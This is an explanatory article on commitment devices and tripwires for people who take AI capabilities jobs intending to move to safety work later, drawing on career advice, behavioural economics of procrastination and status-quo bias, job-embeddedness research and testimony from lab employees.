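# Commitment devices and tripwires for leaving AI capabilities work

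## The plan to leave later and the proposals for binding oneself to it

Commitment devices for leaving AI capabilities work are arrangements by which someone who takes a job building more powerful AI systems tries to make sure that she will later leave it. People who consider such devices believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they take the job for the skills and opportunities it offers for a later career in making AI safer. Leaving is difficult because by then they will be some years older, better paid and surrounded by colleagues who are staying.

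*Capabilities work* is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as designing better model architectures or enlarging training runs. *Safety work* aims mainly to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems, such as research on getting models to do what people intend or tests for dangerous abilities. *Career capital* is the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later work more effective.

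Ruth, an invented researcher, is 27, has just finished a doctorate in machine learning, and thinks there is a serious chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in her lifetime. In January 2027 she joins the training team of a frontier lab, one of the few companies building the most capable models. Her job is to make large training runs more efficient, which is capabilities work by any definition. She plans to stay two years, learn how such models are built, save some money, and move in January 2029 to a group that does safety work. Part of her pay comes as shares that become hers in instalments over four years. She has told two friends about the plan but has not written it down, and nothing will happen to her if she stays past January 2029.

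Real careers sometimes look roughly like this from the outside. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research into training models there and, before that, at OpenAI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan does not report that Coxon had meant to leave from the start, so his case is evidence that people do leave training work over its risks, but not that plans like Ruth's succeed.

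### The career-capital argument and the dispute over it

The argument for Ruth's plan is that two years of small harm are justified by a larger good. A junior researcher adds little to a lab that would train its next model without her, and what she learns there is hard to learn elsewhere and may improve her safety work for decades. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions from a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. The expert thought the benefits to safety were much larger than that. This comparison depends on the expert's further premise that bringing powerful AI somewhat closer today does little harm to safety.

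The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the plan outright. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told his hosts that their guidance on this point was very wrong. He accepts taking a lab job to do safety work if one has checked that the work is real, but he calls it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to join OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital while building what they fear. He estimates that only hundreds of people, perhaps the low thousands, are advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and he advises against joining them. People who need AI experience, he argues, can get it at the many firms that aren't doing this.

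Part of this disagreement is about how many people to count. If only 500 to 2,000 people matter, Ruth's share of the work is three to twelve times the 1/6,000 that the conference count suggests. Shares also differ from person to person. Another expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted held that top researchers and engineers account for large parts of total progress, and that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has two effects, slowing capabilities and speeding up safety. The conference figure probably makes a plan like Ruth's look less harmful than it is, because it measures an average author in the whole field and she is joining one of the few teams whose output sets the field's pace.

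The kind of work matters as well. A third expert thought the label "capabilities" nearly useless and asked instead whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). This expert's main example was more efficient training of large models. The expert advised against such work, even when it teaches a great deal, unless it clearly benefits safety or comes with careful safeguards. Andrew Critch, a researcher worried about extinction risk from AI, drew the line by seniority in an email published as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. He was uneasy about sending safety-minded people into capabilities research, but made an exception for very junior people who use general AI research to build skills until they can contribute to safety. Ruth is junior enough for the exception, but it is doubtful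 that work on a frontier training team counts as "general AI research".

Whatever one thinks of the sizes, the plan is only as good as the departure. Let *h* be the harm that Ruth's job does in a year, *T* the number of years she stays, *p* the chance that she really does move to safety work, and *B* the good she then does beyond what she could have done had she learned her trade somewhere harmless. On average the plan comes out ahead only if

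*p* × *B* > *h* × *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year on the training team does one unit of harm and that *B* is four units. If she stays two years, the plan does net good only if the chance that she moves is better than even. If she stays four years, it can at best break even, and only if she is certain to move. Delay may also reduce *B*, since safety work is worth less once the decisive systems exist. Commitment devices aim to keep *p* high and *T* low. They don't help someone who rejects this calculation because they think it wrong to do serious harm now for the sake of good later.

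### What a commitment device can do

A *commitment device* is an arrangement made now that makes a plan harder to abandon later or adds a penalty for abandoning it. Many of these devices rest on an *exit condition*, an event or state that a person has written down in advance as her trigger for leaving. A *tripwire* is an observable sign that the exit condition now holds, and it forces a decision or a departure. Ruth might write that she will leave if her lab stops taking safety seriously. This condition is too vague to bind her, because she will have to judge for herself whether it has been met, and she will be busy. She would have a tripwire if she added that she will give notice within thirty days of the company deleting a particular promise from its published safety policy.

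The wording also matters because safety work and capabilities work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a standard technique for making models behave as intended, and it has also made them much easier to sell. If Ruth promises only to "leave capabilities work", she can keep the promise by taking a safety job at the same company, even if that work also makes the models easier to sell.

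A device can do any of four things, and many combine them.

*It can raise the cost of staying.* Ruth could give a friend $50,000, with instructions to donate it to a cause Ruth dislikes if she is still on the training team in February 2029. The sum has to be large compared with what she would earn in another year at the lab, and the friend has to be willing to donate it.

*It can make leaving easier.* Ruth could live on half her salary, keep a year's expenses in cash and stay in touch with the groups that might hire her. This doesn't commit her to leaving, since she is still just as free to stay. It helps if, in 2029, she wants to leave and fears she can't afford to, but not if she no longer wants to.

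*A commitment device can take the decision away.* She could ask for a fixed-term contract instead of a permanent one, or accept a post at a safety institute that starts in January 2029. She would then leave by default and have to act in order to stay. With jobs, this seldom removes the decision completely, because the lab can offer her a new contract and she can back out of the post.

*It can make others notice.* If she announces her date, or asks her old supervisor to ring her in the autumn of 2028, she will have to explain any delay to someone who heard her original reasons. This works only if the other person remembers and cares enough to raise an awkward subject.

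### The advice from 80,000 Hours since 2023

For people in Ruth's position, the most prominent public guidance has come from 80,000 Hours. It asked 22 people it considered well informed, and knew to disagree, whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and it published their answers anonymously. One told people early in their careers to go ahead if the job suits them, since on a wide range of views the training is worth more than the harm a junior does. A second favoured such jobs for building skills if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and continues to read about it, and opposed them otherwise. Others opposed taking such roles. One of them argued that if a safety problem takes ten years to solve even with advanced AI at hand, and the world has only five years after such AI arrives, then the work has to start now, and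 speeding up capabilities leaves less time for it. Two of the eleven also warned that comfort, promotion and new friends can keep people in such jobs or change what they believe.

The sample is small, and 80,000 Hours chose it for its range of views. The answers show which considerations informed people weigh, but not how many people took such jobs intending to leave, or how many of those people left.

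In June 2023 80,000 Hours drew on these answers for a review of working at leading AI labs. Its verdict was "it's complicated", but it leaned towards the career-capital case for people early in their careers. For them, it judged, career capital is probably the biggest effect of such a job and generally matters more than the direct impact of the work. It also judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities is probably harmful, and was unsure whether taking such a job is morally permissible. Its advice on leaving was "Be ready to switch". Repeating one of the anonymous experts almost word for word, it told readers to avoid financial or psychological positions that would make leaving very hard, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave. It also recommended saving enough to cover at least six to twelve months without pay.

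The revision came in August 2024. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the intervening year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about such jobs. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the struggle that followed. Several senior safety staff had resigned, and it had emerged that the company used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The revised text changed "Be ready to switch" to "Be ready to quit". It added advice to keep money and intellectual influences outside the company, and to keep friends outside it too, so that readers do not end up talking only to people whose incomes depend on its success. It also discusses "golden handcuffs", pay so high, and so weighted towards those who stay, that some people leave later than they think they should. It no longer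 gives the figure of six to twelve months' savings.

In the revision, 80,000 Hours also took a harder line on jobs like Ruth's, recommending that people avoid research and engineering roles that make models more powerful unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It gave little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, because a job offer is some evidence that one would do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that the labs are short of talent. Koehler and colleagues were wary of taking a somewhat harmful job for the good one will do afterwards, because people can use the same reasoning to excuse unethical conduct. They urged people to try hard to build their career capital elsewhere, though they would not say that the argument for taking such a job is never right.

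The online version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* still gives August 2024 as its last substantial update and describes the leading companies as of that summer. Later edits added the new names of government institutes and OpenAI's 2025 legal fight over its structure, but did not change the advice on leaving. A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, offers free individual advice to people at frontier companies and tells them that their influence "may disappear soon". It holds up two former OpenAI employees as examples: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project.

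All of this advice is about being ready to leave, and very little of it binds anyone to leaving. Ruth could follow all of it by saving, seeing her old friends, reading the safety literature and asking herself each month whether she would be able to leave. She could truthfully answer yes every time and still be on the training team in 2031. In terms of the four functions, the advice makes leaving easier. Her friends outside might notice if she stays, but nobody has suggested that she give them a date for her departure.

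### Proposals with more grip

Individuals have proposed firmer measures, mostly in 2025 and 2026 and mostly on internet forums about AI risk. The mildest is close to the 80,000 Hours advice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, though he granted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. An Anthropic employee has published a few of the exit conditions he wrote for himself, some of them before he joined. An OpenAI researcher has drafted a pledge for safety staff at the labs not to do capabilities work. Another safety researcher, while applying to a frontier company, promised friends to give away any pay beyond what a less lucrative alternative would offer. *Could Frontier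 AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes that researchers promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months once enough staff at every frontier lab have promised the same.

None of these quite fits Ruth. The pledge and the promise about pay concern people in safety jobs, and the collective stoppage is temporary. She needs a date or a condition for leaving a capabilities job for good, and a consequence if she stays. Luc Brinkman's "AI Safety Pledge" comes closest, though he calls it a very early idea and is not sure it is desirable. People moving into the field would promise to spend the coming years on safety work or else donate 10% of their income to it. If they later returned to safety work, they could take back their contributions to support themselves while doing it. One of Brinkman's aims is to narrow the pay gap between safety work and other jobs, but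 the pledge would not narrow it much for Ruth. If her lab pays twice what a safety group would, giving up a tenth of her salary closes a fifth of the gap.

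## How an intended departure is postponed

Ruth could still be on the training team in 2031 without ever having decided to stay. Each month she might sincerely mean to leave, then find a reason to wait until the next. Economists explain this pattern by *present bias*, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* gives the example of an unpleasant task that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose 1 April. When that day arrives, most people are inclined to put the task off, even though it will then take longer. The paper presents this as common experience, not as an experimental result.

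In their model, a person adds up her present and future costs and benefits, counting those in the present period in full and multiplying all later ones by a number β between 0 and 1. A β of 1 means she has no present bias, and the bias grows as β falls. The model also includes ordinary discounting, which steadily reduces a benefit's value the further off it is, but this makes little difference over a few months and is left out of the calculations here.

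### Why next month looks better

Suppose that leaving costs Ruth *c* in the month she does it and brings her *v* a month from the following month on. The cost *c* covers what she has to bear at once, such as the conversation with her manager, the interviews, and an instalment of shares that she would have received in a few weeks. The benefit *v* is the value she puts on a month of safety work instead of capabilities work, less the pay she gives up in that month. If she has *N* months of benefit ahead of her, leaving now is worth

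β*vN* − *c*.

If she leaves next month instead, she loses one month of benefit, but the cost now lies in the future too and shrinks with everything else. Seen from today, that plan is worth

β(*v*(*N* − 1) − *c*).

Subtracting the value of leaving next month from the value of leaving now gives β*v* − (1 − β)*c*, so leaving now is at least as good only if

β*v* ≥ (1 − β)*c*.

The left side is the month of benefit Ruth loses by waiting, as she values it today. The right side is the relief of moving the cost out of the present. *N* has dropped out. She may have years of valuable work ahead of her, but they don't affect the comparison, because she expects nearly all of them whichever month she chooses.

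If *c* is 20, *v* is 4 and β is 0.8, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 4, so Ruth waits if she trusts herself to leave next month. A month later she faces the same numbers and waits again. Her original plan was still sincere. In 2027, January and February 2029 were both in the future, so she weighted both by 0.8 and preferred January because it would bring one more month of safety work. Her preference changes only when January comes. Each delay seems to her to gain 0.8, but by the standards she held in 2027 it loses 4, which adds up to 48 over a year to put off a cost of 20.

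Quite small changes would get Ruth to leave. If *v* were 5, or if *c* were 16, the two sides would be equal, and any further rise in *v* or fall in *c* would be enough. Saving money and keeping in touch with possible employers can therefore be enough for someone who wants to leave but keeps putting it off. A bonus due in three weeks raises *c* and encourages delay, while a salary that will be higher for years lowers *v*. If the salary pushes *v* below zero, Ruth prefers to stay and isn't procrastinating.

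A true last chance to leave works because it removes the option of waiting another month. Suppose a safety institute will give Ruth a post only if she starts this month, and nothing like it will come up again. With 24 months of benefit ahead, leaving is worth 0.8 × 4 × 24 = 76.8 to her against a cost of 20, so she goes. If she expects the institute to agree to a February start, she can wait after all, and she again compares 3.2 with 4. A date she sets for herself has the same weakness, because she can move it whenever it arrives.

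The last chance to leave also has to come early enough. Suppose Ruth thinks safety work will be worth doing for only 24 more months, because the decisive systems will exist by then. With seven months left, she would still rather leave next month than now. With six left, leaving is worth 0.8 × 4 × 6 = 19.2, which does not outweigh the downsides, so she stays at the lab, even though she never compared it with the safety job and chose the lab.

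### People who foresee the delay and people who don't

All these delays depend on Ruth's belief that she will act next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people *sophisticated* if they know how present-biased they will be later, and *naive* if they believe they won't be. In their main example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive person keeps expecting to write it the following week and misses the best one. The sophisticated person skips the first Saturday but writes the report on the second, because she knows she would put it off again on the third.

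The rising cost in this example fits a lab career better than a constant *c*, at least where promotions and new share grants make leaving later more expensive. But foresight helps even if the cost stays the same. With the earlier numbers, Ruth would accept a delay of one month, which costs her 3.2 and saves her 4, but not a delay of two months, which costs 6.4. If she knows that she would wait again next month, she leaves now. She may therefore delay by a month, but not by several years.

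Most people probably fall between the two types. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, therefore added a person who knows that she will be present-biased but underestimates how much. If Ruth's β is 0.8 and she believes that it will be 0.84 next month, she expects leaving to be worth 3.36 to her then, against 3.2 for waiting. She counts on leaving next month, waits, and makes the same mistake every month. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some task that the person will put off for ever. They note that endless delay is partly a product of their simple model, since outside deadlines and experience can end it. But they suspect that people learn slowly about their own delays and don't apply the lesson to other situations. Someone who knows that she always files her taxes late may still trust her date for leaving a job.

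A naive person sees no reason to use a commitment device. She is sure that she will leave in January 2029, so arranging a forfeit for staying seems like needless trouble. In the model, naive people never use such devices. The people who most need a device are therefore the least likely to look for one. A friend can, however, use this confidence to argue for a forfeit. If Ruth is certain that she will leave on time, she should also be certain that she will never pay the forfeit, so she can hardly object to its cost.

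Not all the evidence on foresight fits the model. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, used a new measure to sort participants into types and had them do an effortful task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what O'Donoghue and Rabin's model implies. A short task with three possible dates is very different from resigning, and the result depends on whether the measure sorted people correctly. It still gives reason to doubt that knowing she procrastinates is enough to keep Ruth from putting off her departure.

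### Waiting for a better job

Ruth will usually have several possible exits, and in the model this can make her leave later. Suppose she has one offer, an ordinary safety job worth 4 a month, and taking it up is a burden of 10. Waiting a month would lose her 3.2 and save her 2, so she goes at once. Now add a chance to lead her own research project, worth 6 a month, which would first require exhausting preparation, a burden of 40. Over 24 months the project is worth 75.2 to her today and the ordinary job 66.8, so she plans on the project. But putting off the preparation for a month loses her 4.8 and saves her 8, so she puts it off. On these numbers, a naive Ruth turns down the ordinary job for eight months without ever starting the preparation, and by the time she wants the job, somebody else may have taken it.

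O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person whose savings earn 1%. She could easily move them to an account that pays 6%, but leaves them for years because she always means to search for one that pays 6.2%. They also show that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones, since caring more about a goal can lead them to choose a more ambitious plan, which takes more effort up front. This happens only when there is a choice of plans. If there is only one, caring more about the goal makes delay less likely. Somebody who believes that her career affects the risk of a catastrophe is likely to choose the ambitious plan, so she would do well to decide in advance which job is good enough.

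Visible preparation is weak evidence that Ruth is leaving. In a later paper on long projects, O'Donoghue and Rabin show how people can put effort into projects they never complete. Ruth might spend her evenings on a research proposal and go to two interviews, and still be at the lab a year later.

### Preferring a job because one already has it

A person can also stay without putting off the decision, because of *status-quo bias*, a preference for the current state that is stronger than its merits explain. If Ruth has this bias, the lab compares well with the safety job partly because she is already there. A last chance to leave helps only with delay, since it forces her to choose but she may still choose to stay.

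Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly in business schools, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. Some students saw all the options presented as new, while others saw the same options with one described as the existing arrangement. One question asked them to choose between teaching jobs that differed in location, prestige, pay and the chance of a permanent post. When a job on the East Coast and one on the West Coast were both new offers, 26% chose the West Coast job, compared with 79% when it was described as their current job.

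That is one of the largest effects in the study. For another pair of jobs, 77% chose one job when it was a new offer and 80% when it was their current job, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the questions, an option that half of people would choose if every option were new would attract an estimated 59% or so if it were the existing one. This advantage was greater for unpopular options and, relative to the alternatives, greater when there were more of them.

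The finding has held up fairly well. In a preregistered study, *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. They judged the original samples too small for precise estimates. They found the bias in three of the four questions, including the one about teaching jobs, where it was larger than in the original, but little sign of it in a choice of car colour. Some of the apparent bias over jobs could be reasonable. One explanation the researchers consider is that changing a car's colour costs nothing, whereas people asked about leaving a job may think of moving house and losing friends even if the question doesn't mention them. People may also assume that they know more about the job they have.

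The same difficulty affects the evidence from real choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared the health plans of new and long-serving employees at Harvard. About 10% of those who joined in 1986 chose the old standard plan, while 31% of all other employees were in it, and the gap remained among people of similar age. Only about 3% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some long-serving staff may have stayed in their plan to keep their doctor. In a national pension scheme for teachers, members could redirect their contributions between bonds and shares every year at no charge, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. This is weaker evidence of bias than the health plan data, because new members made much the same choices as old ones.

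Much of what keeps a researcher in a lab is absent from decisions about health plans and pensions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real decisions than in their questionnaire, because people have lived with their real choices, may have defended them to others, and tend to regret a bad result more when it came from acting than from doing nothing. In an informal classroom exercise, they also found that about 60% of students would keep funding a disappointing product they had chosen to launch, against about 35% when another team had launched it. Ruth, too, chose her job at the lab and explained to her friends why it was a good idea.

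Their design suggests a test in which she imagines that she already works at the safety group, on its salary and with friends there, and that the lab has just offered her the job she has now. If she would turn the offer down, her wish to stay comes partly from already being at the lab. She should then list the real drawbacks of moving separately, since those can justify staying even when the job itself would not attract her.

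### Levitt's coin toss

Bias in a questionnaire doesn't show that people would be better off if they made a change. To find out, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website in 2013 where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin (Levitt 2016, *Heads or Tails*). Visitors chose a question and said how likely they were to make the change, and the coin then randomly favoured change or staying put. If it favoured change, the site encouraged them to act within two months. Levitt surveyed visitors two and six months after the toss. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job, the most popular of the important questions.

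After two months, people whose coin favoured change were about 25 percentage points more likely to report having made it than those whose coin favoured staying. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the difference was about 12 points. Because the coin divided people by luck, comparing the two groups avoids the problem that people who quit differ in many ways from people who stay. Suppose that heads raised the share of people who quit by 12 points and average happiness in the whole group by 0.24 on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only through quitting, those who quit because of it must have gained an average of two points.

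Using this method, Levitt found no clear effect on happiness after two months. After six months, he found a large effect for important decisions, about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). He also found a large and statistically significant gain at six months for job quitting considered separately, though the estimates for single questions were imprecise. In the journal version, Levitt (2021) also reports that people the coin had told to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions.

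In the same study, people had made fewer changes after two months than they had predicted. Even among those who had been certain they would change, only about 80% had done so if the coin came up heads, and fewer than half if it came up tails. The shortfall was gone after six months, so the delay was mostly a matter of months, not the endless delay in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. However, these people had sought help with the decision and received a push with a two-month limit, and Ruth may not seek help or receive such a push.

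The participants were volunteers, mostly young, male and well educated, who knew Levitt's popular work and were willing to let a coin influence their lives. Many never answered the later surveys, and the data on what participants did and how happy they were came largely from their own reports. About 30% had named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. Among participants whose friend or relative replied at two months, about 86% of those who had followed the coin returned their own survey, compared with about 80% of those who hadn't. Levitt concluded that the coin probably affected behaviour less than it appeared to, but he saw less reason to think that the happiness results were badly wrong.

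Levitt's estimates apply to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. Among those people, the ones who made an important change were, on average, happier for it six months later. If Ruth has been evenly torn for months, that is a modest reason for her to leave. It is not a reason for someone who clearly prefers to stay at the lab to go, and it doesn't show that leaving would help AI safety, since Levitt measured only how people felt about their own lives. It is relevant to Ruth's fear that she would be miserable after leaving, and the six-month results are more encouraging about that than the two-month ones.

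## How colleagues and the workplace change the wish to leave

By January 2029 Ruth may be staying because she no longer wants to leave, not because she is procrastinating. In the earlier calculation, leaving brought her 4 units a month, which could be 10 for the safety work less 6 for the pay she gives up. If two years at the lab lower the value she puts on the safety work from 10 to 5, leaving makes her worse off by 1 unit a month, and she prefers to stay. While she was only procrastinating, waiting another month seemed to gain her 0.8, so an immediate penalty of 1 for staying would have got her to leave. Once she has changed her mind, with 24 months ahead of her, leaving looks worse than staying by 39.2, so the penalty has to be about forty times as large.

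A workplace can weaken an employee's wish to leave even if her beliefs about AI stay the same, because it gives her more to lose by leaving. It can also change her beliefs about how dangerous AI is or whether her own job makes things worse.

### Links, fit and sacrifice

Research on resignations long focused mainly on what makes employees unhappy. In *Why People Stay* (2001), Terence Mitchell and colleagues studied what keeps people in a job, including one they don't much like. They called this *job embeddedness* and divided it into links (a person's ties to other people and groups), fit (how well the job, the organisation and the local community suit her) and sacrifice (what she would lose by leaving).

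Mitchell and colleagues measured embeddedness with a questionnaire of about forty items, which they gave to staff of a supermarket chain and a hospital. For links, employees gave facts such as how long they had worked there, how many colleagues depended on them, and whether they owned their home. For fit and sacrifice, they rated their agreement with statements about, for example, how much their colleagues resembled them or how much they would give up by leaving. The researchers later checked who had resigned. People with high scores had resigned less often, and the score improved predictions of who would resign even after the researchers accounted for job satisfaction, commitment to the employer, other job options and job hunting.

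Kaifeng Jiang and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis, *When and How Is Job Embeddedness Predictive of Turnover?*, pooled 65 samples totalling 42,907 people. It confirmed that people who are more embedded at work or in their community are less likely to resign. The relation is modest, with a correlation of about −0.2 for embeddedness at work and a weaker one for the community. If half of a company's staff resigned, a correlation of −0.2 would mean that roughly 40% of the more embedded half left, compared with 60% of the less embedded half. Embeddedness at work predicted resignations better in public organisations and in mostly female samples, so the relation may be weaker at frontier labs, which are private companies where men hold most of the technical jobs.

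Part of the correlation may also run the other way, with plans to leave lowering some people's scores. Someone who plans to leave in two years has less reason to buy a flat or join a second team.

Ruth's links grow without her trying. After two years on the training team, she is on call when a large run fails, two colleagues rely on code that only she understands, and she shares a flat with someone from the next team. Her fit grows as she gets better at her daily work. She arrived as a beginner at making training runs efficient and is now one of the few people who do it really well, but a small safety group that studies modest models would have little use for the skill. If she left, she would sacrifice money, her access to unreleased models, the promotion her manager has hinted at, and the feeling of knowing what is coming before the public does.

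Much of this is the career capital she came for, but the plan works only to the extent that she can take it with her. She will keep her savings and general engineering skill when she leaves, but not her place in the team. Keeping to herself for two years would make leaving easier, but she would have fewer of the connections that were supposed to justify the job. When two tasks are equally useful to the lab, a better compromise is to choose the one that teaches her something a safety group could use.

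Embeddedness research is about leaving an employer, but Ruth wants to leave a kind of work. If she moved to a safety team in the same lab, she would keep her flat, most of her friends and her shares. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports similar moves in November 2026, when the company was transferring more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push its models forward to projects on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. Management decided on these transfers, so they are not evidence that individuals carry out their own plans, but they do show that a researcher can change her work and keep most of what ties her to the company.

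### Testimony from inside the labs

One of the anonymous experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that people can stay in a comfortable role, keep getting promoted, and never get round to the core safety work. The same expert thought that people at capabilities labs tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed much of this on motivated reasoning and social conformity. Another expert was more worried about *value drift*, a change in beliefs or values that one's earlier self would not endorse. This expert imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind for the skills, makes friends among AI researchers, and comes to admire the systems. This person eventually agrees that the risk is overblown, without having met any argument that would have convinced them at the start.

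More recent testimony suggests that fear of AI can survive years in a lab. Jacob Coxon, a training researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as responsible as themselves. According to Nolan, two Anthropic employees who lead safety teams, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Marks added that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had also signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Marks was giving an impression, not survey results, and the pattern he described could arise because worried people founded Anthropic or because the company promotes them.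 Still, if long service usually persuaded people that AI is safe, we would expect senior employees to be less concerned.

At a company like that, Ruth is more likely to lose a different belief, that leaving would do any good. There are serious arguments for staying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this conclusion, but it is reasonable. Ruth could accept it, remain as frightened as she was in 2027, and conclude that a careful person ought to stay on the training team. A friend who asked only whether she still took the risk seriously would not notice that she had changed her mind about leaving.

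Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for about as long as Ruth plans to work, and did a similar kind of work. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes joining in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research (training models by rewarding success) and later leading a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh quit after almost two years, partly because of no longer being sure that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

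The letter explains how good intentions can work against leaving. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and safety compromises that serve that end become easier to justify. This case depends on the competitors being worse, so employees have a motive to think badly of them. People who see themselves as altruists also find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had doubts while still at the company, but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Coxon similarly said in an interview that he thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead (Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

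Both had left by the time they spoke, and people who have just resigned have their own reasons to find fault with their former employer. Zarkesh's reservations also grew stronger during three months of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Those conversations may have corrected a bias Zarkesh picked up at Anthropic, or they may have introduced another.

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022, expecting to help decide how the company's models could do the most good, but most of those decisions had already been made. According to his *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), by November he doubted that the commercial work mattered or that the alignment research would hold up for more powerful models. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, so he told himself to be more open-minded. In December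 a friend outside the company told him that he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but because he couldn't win any of the arguments at work, he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. When he complained to his manager that he wasn't getting to the projects he believed in, the manager told him to work longer hours to fit them in.

Vendrov wrote from memory more than three years later, and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. His doubts never went away, but he treated them as a weakness in his own reasoning, and someone who does that can stay for a long time while thinking they ought to leave. His friend, who had no part in those arguments, saw the problem at once.

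Money may matter less than outsiders assume. When others in an online discussion suggested that Anthropic shares would distort an employee's judgement, one employee who holds them replied that they contribute only a tiny fraction of the bias. The employee named stronger influences: the social environment, a stable job with high status, reluctance to say something wrong or hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. Someone objected that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, which is a good reason not to treat the employee's ranking as a measurement. But if the ranking is even roughly right, Ruth could give away all her shares and still feel most of the pressure to stay.

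Coxon's exit fits the embeddedness theory quite well. Although he had done training research for three years, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he'd had little time to form links there. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but still had shares in OpenAI, as Mills reports. He made a real financial sacrifice, but was in a more comfortable position than someone whose only shares are in the company she is leaving. His earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic was from one training job to another, and the reports of his resignation don't mention a new job in safety work.

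Nobody appears to have published a count of people who took capabilities jobs intending to move to safety work, or of how many of them did. Public testimony can't supply these numbers. Zarkesh remarks that not many people leave Anthropic, but those who stay include people who never planned to leave. People who come to enjoy a long career on a training team have little reason to write about the plan they dropped.

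### Law students who meant to work in the public interest

The closest measured parallel is *public interest drift* in American law schools, where many students arrive hoping to represent poor clients or work for causes, and leave for firms that represent companies. Robert Stover's *Making It and Breaking It* (1989) followed a class at the University of Denver and found that the share of students whose first choice was a public-interest job fell from about a third at the start to about a sixth at the end. Stover asked the same class both times, so the kind of people who enrol can't explain the fall. But he studied only one class at one school, decades ago.

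Robert Granfield studied Harvard law students in the 1980s through observation, questionnaires and long interviews, and published the results in *Making Elite Lawyers* (1992). Many arrived with ideals of social justice, and most went on to large corporate firms. They seldom thought of this as giving up their ideals. Some pointed to the free legal work their firm allowed, or to the good a well-placed lawyer can do. Others said they would stay for only a few years, which is very close to Ruth's plan. That should worry her, because many of the students probably meant it too, and believing the job was temporary made it easier to accept.

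For *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (2018), John Bliss studied how students' sense of themselves changes at an elite law school. He interviewed students and asked them to draw maps of their identities, showing which parts of their lives were central to who they were. Those heading for large firms tended to place their professional role at a distance from the rest of themselves, while those who kept to public-interest careers tended to put it near the centre. A student who thinks "this is only my job" may feel her values are intact and so see no urgent reason to leave. The method can't show whether this distance led students towards the firms or they adopted it after choosing one.

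The law-school evidence does not isolate the influence of fellow students. Large firms recruit early and in great numbers, public-interest employers have few openings and hire late, and many graduates have heavy debts. A student could keep all her ideals and still take the firm job for these reasons. Ruth probably won't be short of money, but the lab may promote her on a regular schedule while safety groups hire only occasionally. Her position is also worse because the law students drifted before they had started at a firm, whereas she will already have the well-paid job, the colleagues and the habits.

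### Counts of value drift among effective altruists

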